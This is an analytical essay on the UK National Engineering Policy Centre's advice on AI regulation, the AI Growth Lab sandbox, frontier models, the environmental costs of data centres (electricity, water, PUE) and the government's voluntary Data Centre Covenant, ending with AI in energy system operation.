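| Regulators lack skills | £10 million for regulators, announced in February 2024 |
| "AI safety" must include physical harm | An AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023 to study advanced models and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025 |

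No document credits the Centre with any of this. The rule on algorithmic tools fits the Centre's argument that the computer's role in a decision matters more than whether the program is AI, but the standard behind the rule is older than the response. Others were also calling for better-resourced regulators. In May 2024, a parliamentary committee backed the use of existing regulators but worried that they had too little money compared with the companies they oversee, according to a statement carried by wired-gov.

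The central team was slow to start. The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024) found that at the end of November 2023, eight months after the white paper, regulators still didn't know the team's status or how it would work.

The government elected in July 2024 promised legislation for developers of the most powerful AI models but does not appear to have introduced a bill. As of late 2026, the UK still seems to have no general AI law. Existing regulators apply the principles under their own powers, and some uses of AI are covered by specific laws, such as the Automated Vehicles Act.

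### The AI Growth Lab

In October 2025 the government turned to loosening rules. In *AI Growth Lab* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked for evidence on an economy-wide sandbox where companies could deploy AI products that current regulation hinders. *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* (2025), from the technology industry's trade body, techUK, lists time-limited exemptions among the sandbox's aims.

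The Royal Academy of Engineering's January 2026 consultation response, *AI Growth Lab*, supported a lab run from central government with staff seconded from regulators. The Academy responded alone, after consulting its Fellows and award holders. The IET also replied separately, as did BCS in *BCS' response to the AI Growth Lab consultation* (Penketh, 2026), so the government received at least three responses from members of a partnership that exists to give it a single answer.

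The Academy later considered the nuclear regulator's difficulty from the developer's point of view. Safety rules for workplace equipment, construction sites and drones are largely written for machines with fixed functions and deterministic behaviour. Designers respond by fencing robots in or running them slowly, and they hesitate to improve the AI once a regulator has approved it. The Academy's experts said that some regulators seem to want deterministic evidence for every scenario, which is mathematically impossible to provide for some learning systems. The 2022 workshop had treated this mainly as a problem of proving safety, but by 2026 the Academy also saw it as a barrier to innovation.

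The Academy said the lab should never suspend fundamental safety protections, basic data protection, equality duties, cybersecurity requirements or workers' protections, and that people affected by a trial should keep their existing ways to complain. Companies would need an initial safety and risk case, a named senior person accountable for the trial and a plan for reverting to the old system. They would have flexibility in how they produce evidence, and regulators would have flexibility in how they review it. For example, a company might update its model during a trial without new approval each time, as long as the system stayed within agreed operating conditions.

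That distinction will be hard to maintain, because some evidence requirements are themselves safety protections. Renewing approval after a software change is a burden when the change is harmless, but it is also how a regulator finds harmful changes. The Academy proposed controlling changes and monitoring the system after each one. This should catch frequent faults quickly, but a short trial may end before a rare fault appears.

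The Academy warned against treating a successful pilot as proof of safety in other settings. It would allow a faster route to permanent rule changes only after independent validation and trials with diverse participants, and with parliamentary scrutiny where the law had to change. It also feared that established companies would dominate the lab's agenda, much as the Centre had feared with standards committees.

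The government has not yet committed itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 5 June 2026, the minister responsible, Narayan (2026), still described what the lab "would be" and said that the evidence would inform further policy.

### Does the advice reach frontier models?

Very little of the Centre's advice deals directly with general-purpose frontier models, the most capable systems that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build. Language models appear in its white paper response only in the watermarking example.

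The Royal Academy of Engineering says it sent written evidence in its own name to the House of Lords inquiry on large language models in September 2023. The evidence, one of about 120 submissions, addressed the inquiry's question about what the UK needed to do over the next one to three years. John McDermid and Muffy Calder, both members of the Centre's working group, also gave oral evidence, but they appeared under their university and company posts. The committee recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, with powers to suspend a release. Like the Centre's workshop, it also wanted accredited standards and the use of public contracts to enforce them. Its conclusions do not attribute these ideas to the Academy.

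Parts of the Centre's reasoning also apply to language models, including its case for judging the whole system. A witness from the Alan Turing Institute told the same inquiry, in a transcript published by the UK Parliament, that using a language model to write poetry carries different risks from using one to recommend medical treatment. Existing regulators might therefore be best placed to design new rules.

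The argument is weaker where the hazard comes from the model itself. A hospital can test its own medical assistant, but it can't inspect how the developer trained the underlying model, and a flaw in that model may affect thousands of other products. Criminals who use a model to plan a cyberattack also won't write safety cases. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told a parliamentary committee in published evidence that very few UK rules apply to developing, fine-tuning, hosting or selling AI. The AI Security Institute has tested frontier models and studied how safety cases might work for them, but it depends on companies' cooperation and can't block a release.

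The IET, one of the Centre's partners, proposed in its *AI policy position paper* moving money from language models, which it considered costly for little return, to standards for evaluating safety. Those standards are needed, but language models have since proved more useful than the IET expected.

The Academy's 2026 response comes closer to addressing frontier AI because it lists agentic systems, meaning AI that carries out tasks with little supervision, among the lab's possible priorities, though it gives them only one line. Most of its safeguards, including incident reports, a way to stop the trial and a named person in charge, would suit an AI agent well enough. The requirement to define where the system will and won't operate would be harder to meet. A company can confine a delivery robot to certain streets, but an agent that can browse the web and write its own software has no limits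 on where it operates unless someone builds them.

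## The 2025 report on the environmental costs of AI

In January 2025 the UK government endorsed the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals for building more computing capacity and spreading the use of AI. The plan included AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get faster grid connections, and an AI Energy Council, where ministers would meet energy and technology companies. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed both the plan and the Council. Weeks later the Centre published its advice on how this computing could harm the environment.

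The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Engineering Responsible AI* (2025), subtitled "foundations for environmentally sustainable AI", was a joint project of the Royal Academy of Engineering, the IET and BCS. According to the Academy, it belongs to an Academy programme of the same name that also includes interviews with experts, public summits and a five-layer classification of AI. Tom Rodden, a professor of computing at the University of Nottingham, chaired a working group of twelve. Most were academics, but the group also included Kommy Weldemariam of Amazon and Dawn Childs, then chief executive of Pure Data Centres. The group relied on interviews, one workshop and published figures, and took no measurements of its own.

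Amazon and Pure Data Centres would have to obey any new rules, so their staff had a stake in the result as well as useful knowledge. The group still recommended compulsory reporting, which operators have some reason to resist. None of its proposals would limit the industry's total energy use.

### Where the costs arise

The Centre divided AI into a four-part value chain: *compute* (chips and the connections between them), *infrastructure* (data centres and networks), *algorithms and data* (models and what they learn from), and *interaction and use* (what people do with the models). A choice in one part affects the others. For example, if a company uses a very large model to sort its email, every message takes more computing, which needs more chips and cooling.

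The chain also includes environmental costs outside the data centre. An average chip factory can use more than 37 million litres of purified water a day, according to the Centre. All the data centres in England together use about 1.88 million cubic metres a year, according to H2O Global News' *Data centre water use report calls for new reporting framework in England*, which describes a study by the consultancy WRc. That is about 5 million litres a day, a seventh of what one such factory can use. The factories supply customers worldwide and are mostly abroad, so British rules for data centres can do little to reduce their water use.

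### How much electricity?

The Centre's main claim is that nobody knows how large AI's environmental impact is, because operators don't publish comparable data. There is no consistent way to measure the impact, and AI is hard to separate from the other computing in the same building. In *Engineering responsible AI*, Mylona pointed out to building services engineers that operators may also regard the figures as commercially sensitive.

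To illustrate the uncertainty, the Centre compared two projections from the International Energy Agency. In early 2024, the agency projected that data centres' annual electricity use could grow by as much as 540 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) by 2026, more than Germany used in 2021. In October 2024, it projected growth of 223 TWh by 2030, about what Spain used.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the higher figure is near the top of a range and includes cryptocurrency mining, while the lower one is a central projection. But the agency's next estimate supports the Centre's point. In *Energy and AI*, published in April 2025, the agency estimated that data centres had used about 415 TWh in 2024 and would use about 945 TWh in 2030. That growth of 530 TWh is almost as large as in the higher projection, but comes four years later. Within six months, the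 agency had more than doubled its central estimate of growth to 2030.

British forecasts vary too. In 2024 the head of National Grid suggested that data centres' energy demand could rise sixfold in ten years. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), reports that the national system operator expects their electricity use to quadruple by 2030, from about 2.5 per cent of the UK total. After the AI Energy Council's second meeting, the UK government said only that demand would double "in the coming years". About 140 proposed schemes could need up to 50 gigawatts (GW), more than Britain's current peak demand, according to the law firm Gowling WLG, but developers are unlikely to build all of them.

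Despite this uncertainty, the Centre said it was "clear that current trends are unsustainable". Its direct evidence was Microsoft's admission that AI had made the company's climate goals harder to reach. This shows that a company is struggling to meet its own target, but not that a country can't supply enough clean power. The Centre's argument about timing is stronger. Data centres last for many years, so ministers who wait for good data before setting any rules may be left with buildings that are expensive to change. Compulsory reporting is easy to justify on this basis because it is fairly cheap and would reduce the uncertainty, but costlier requirements need better evidence.

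### The five steps

As a first step, the Centre recommended requiring UK data centres to report their energy and water use, the sources of both, their carbon emissions and how much electronic waste they recycle. It also wanted figures for the energy and water used, and the carbon emitted, by individual AI services. Site totals help planners judge the load on the local grid, but customers choosing between models need figures for each service. The Centre also asked for a standard way to report the types of work data centres do, because without one nobody can tell how much of the demand comes from AI.

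The second step was to pass information along the value chain, mainly by making developers publish *model cards*, short documents describing a model, including its environmental impact. Users would also see the impact of their requests in real time. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's launch statement, research by the IET found that fewer than one in six people in the UK knew about AI's environmental costs. The Centre expected better information to change behaviour, but cited no evidence that people who see such figures choose smaller models.

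The Centre next recommended requirements for data centres, first in the AI Growth Zones and later at older sites. The strictest was to use no drinking water for cooling. Many data centres cool themselves by evaporating water, which then can't return to the local supply. Google reported that about 78 per cent of the water it withdrew worldwide in 2023 came from drinkable sources. Operators can instead use water unfit for drinking, or recirculate the same water in a closed loop. The Centre also wanted them to reuse servers and make waste heat available to nearby buildings.

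Operators would have to match all their electricity with certificates for carbon-free energy, backed by data on when and where that energy was generated. Without such data, a company can use certificates for solar power generated at noon to cover electricity from a gas plant at midnight. The Centre cited a *Guardian* investigation that found emissions from four technology companies' data centres might be up to 662 per cent higher than the companies reported. Much of that gap exists because certificates reduce reported emissions.

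The fourth step was to collect and keep less data. The Centre proposed revising laws that require organisations to retain data, and using the planned National Data Library to demonstrate good practice. This step is the vaguest of the five and includes no estimate of how much energy it would save. It is also in some tension with the Centre's advice on safety, since accident investigators need detailed records and medical software needs data from a wide range of patients.

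Finally, the Centre asked the government to attach environmental conditions to its spending on AI, including procurement, research grants and the AI Growth Zones. This is the most practical step, because ministers can set conditions on public money without a new law.

### Power usage effectiveness

The Centre wanted operators to report figures including *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site that draws a steady 15 megawatts (MW), of which 10 MW goes to the computers, has a PUE of 1.5. The other 5 MW runs the cooling and lighting or turns into heat in the power equipment. A site with no such overhead would have a PUE of 1.

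The ratio leaves out water, and evaporative cooling often needs less electricity than the alternatives, so an operator can improve its PUE by using more water. It also leaves out carbon, so a site that runs on gas can have the same PUE as one that runs on wind. The ratio does not depend on whether the computing is useful, and an idle server counts in the same way as one that is analysing medical scans.

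Saving energy can even worsen a data centre's PUE. If the operator in the example installs chips that do the same work with 8 MW, and the overhead stays at 5 MW, the site's total falls to 13 MW but its PUE rises to 13/8, or about 1.63. The Centre acknowledged that critics consider PUE flawed and recommended reporting it alongside other measures. That is reasonable, provided nobody ranks data centres by PUE alone.

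### Would the rules drive data centres away?

The Centre conceded that new requirements might deter some companies from building in the UK in the short term. But it said that the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive already requires many of the same actions, and that operators elsewhere were adopting some voluntarily.

The reply works well for reporting and partly for waste heat, both of which the directive covers, but less well for the rest. According to *Too Big to Ignore*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, the EU was still preparing an energy rating scheme for data centres, and minimum standards for energy and water were only a possibility. Some countries have gone further on their own. A witness told MPs that the Netherlands has a compulsory limit on PUE, according to a UK Parliament transcript. But the Centre couldn't cite an EU-wide ban on cooling with drinking water.

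European rules also do not address competition from the United States. Clark and colleagues cite a think-tank estimate that powering a data centre there costs about a quarter as much as in the UK. Developers in the UK can also wait years for permission to connect to the grid. Given these obstacles, the cost of an annual report is unlikely to decide where a company builds. The cost of redesigning a cooling system might matter more, but the Centre did not estimate it.

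### Small models and growing demand

The Centre saw small, specialised models as better for the environment and as an opportunity for British companies. It argued that they need less data and computing than large general models, and often perform nearly as well at their tasks. A company that wants to sort invoices, for example, does not need a model that can also write software. Alex Bardell, a member of the working group who chairs BCS's green IT group, said at the launch that skilled developers with limited computing could still build effective models.

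The argument is sound for a single task, but total demand may not fall. If each task takes a tenth of the energy and people run thirty times as many tasks, total energy use triples. Google, for example, reported in August 2025 that the energy for a typical text request to its Gemini assistant had fallen 33-fold in a year, yet its data centres' electricity use rose by 27 per cent in 2024. The two periods only partly overlap, and Google's data centres also do much other work, but efficiency hadn't stopped the growth.

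Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. The UK has about 2 GW of data centre capacity of all kinds. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (October 2026) gives the government's estimate that the country will need 6 GW for AI alone by 2030. Ministers still plan for much more capacity even though they know about the gains in efficiency. One told the House of Lords in July 2025 that new chips were cutting energy use a thousandfold, according to Westminster Brief's *Data Centres*.

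Members of the AI Energy Council broadly agreed that *inference*, running models after training, would dominate AI's demand for energy, according to UK government minutes. They disagreed about how much of this work would move from data centres to phones, laptops and other local devices. Such a move would reduce demand on the grid around large data centres, but the devices would still use electricity.

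The Centre warned that AI agents built from small models that constantly query each other might use as much energy as one large model. Its advice to choose the smallest adequate model is good for buyers, but a government that wants to limit total demand would need other measures, such as a higher carbon price or a limit on grid connections.

### A covenant instead of a law

The government's main response on data centres came in the Covenant, which it published with the Budget on 28 October 2026. The table compares this response with what the Centre had asked for.

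| The Centre's request, February 2025 | The Covenant, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on energy, water, carbon, electronic waste and PUE | Annual reports from "strategic" sites on energy, water, efficiency, emissions and heat reuse; encouragement for existing operators |
| No drinking water for cooling | Minimal demand for public water supplies |
| Ambitious but realistic PUE targets | New sites designed for a PUE of 1.3 or better |
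| Set quantities of waste heat available for reuse | Heat reuse where there is a viable local user |
| Certificates for 100 per cent carbon-free energy | A general expectation to support clean power and net zero |

The Covenant is voluntary, but strategic data centres that meet its tests get help connecting to the grid faster. Developers badly want faster connections, so for the largest new sites the offer may work almost as well as a legal requirement. It also partly eases the worry about driving investment away, because companies get something in return.

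The Covenant will do less about existing sites, because an operator that already has its grid connection has little to gain from it. Six existing facilities use 65 per cent of the water that England's data centres consume, according to the WRc study. The PUE target applies to a building's design, and a new site that is half empty will probably perform worse than its design figure. Cutting PUE from 1.5 to 1.3 also saves only 13 per cent of the electricity for the same computing, which is small compared with the growth the government wants.

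Kat Jones, who coordinates campaigns against data centres in Scotland, called the Covenant "completely lacking in teeth" (Alexander, 2026, *Completely lacking in teeth*). The government will also let "exceptionally strategic" sites generate their own power, for example with gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection. BusinessGreen's *British Datacentre Covenant* (2026) reported fears that this would increase the use of fossil fuels. The Centre had wanted rules partly to prevent such an increase.

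### Water, and the value of better data

The government has mostly relied on planning to address water use. A minister said in August 2025 that planning decisions should take full account of water scarcity, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data Centres* (2025). Applicants for AI Growth Zone status must provide a statement from the local water supplier, according to CMS's *Powering the Future*. In July 2026, the water companies' trade body complained that the government hadn't properly estimated how much water AI would need, as Collins reported in *UK AI data centers could be given water priority during heatwaves* (2026).

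The available figures suggest that the data centres' water use is more a local problem than a national one. The Centre cited a forecast that England's public water supply will fall short by 3,040 million litres a day in 2040. The data centres now use 5 million litres a day, less than 0.2 per cent of that shortfall. But the six sites that use the most water average more than half a million litres a day each, which could matter a great deal to a town with little to spare.

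Missing data can make AI's environmental costs look larger as well as smaller. Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, found that the Government Digital Sustainability Alliance's own dataset didn't support its warning of a massive water shortfall. WRc's *Data centre study calls for new reporting framework to manage water use* recommended compulsory central reporting on the EU model, much as the Centre had. The government doesn't appear to have introduced such reporting.

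### The AI Energy Council and the missing sequel

The Centre welcomed the AI Energy Council but warned that the problem went beyond energy. The Council lists "Sustainable AI" as one of five subjects, and by July 2025 it had a working group on sustainability. The Council's published list of attendees includes energy companies, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but no water company. Its December 2025 meeting focused on speeding up grid connections, according to the UK government's *Technology and energy ministers discuss grid reform at AI Energy Council meeting* (2025). Lazar attended a meeting in April 2026, so the Academy has had at least some access to the Council's discussions.

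The Centre had described its report as the first on the subject and promised further advice during 2025, but the Royal Academy of Engineering's list of AI publications contains no second report on sustainability. In evidence to the Environmental Audit Committee's *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK* (2026), Childs told MPs in June 2026 that the working group had gone on to support the AI Energy Council. Advice given this way may reach ministers sooner, but outsiders can't examine it as they can a published report.

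### AI in the energy system

The Academy's latest advice is instead about using AI to run the energy system. In September 2026 the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) asked for evidence on where AI could help and what was holding it back. One reason for the interest is that the grid is becoming harder to manage. The national control room's instructions to balance supply and demand rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to more than 200,000. Electric cars, heat pumps and household batteries will add millions more devices to coordinate.

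The government described a future in which highly autonomous agents work throughout the energy system, which "largely runs itself". The Stack's *UK gov seeks advice on regulating AI in the energy sector* highlighted that phrase. The Academy responded in November, arguing for using AI where it improves a defined engineering or operational decision and brings measurable benefits, and against treating greater autonomy as a goal in itself. Its priorities included digitalising the whole system, making data compatible, moving successful applications beyond pilots and checking their safety for as long as they are in use.

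The government and the Academy disagree less than they appear to, because the government presented the autonomous future only as an illustration. For the next two to five years, it thought AI could plausibly improve forecasting and coordination without changing who is accountable. The Academy's principle would matter most after that. An operator could test a wind forecasting model by measuring how much backup power it saves. To let the model issue instructions itself, the operator would then have to show that removing the person brought a further benefit. That might be easy to show for charging thousands of batteries, where people are too slow to approve each instruction, but much harder for deciding which district loses power in an emergency.
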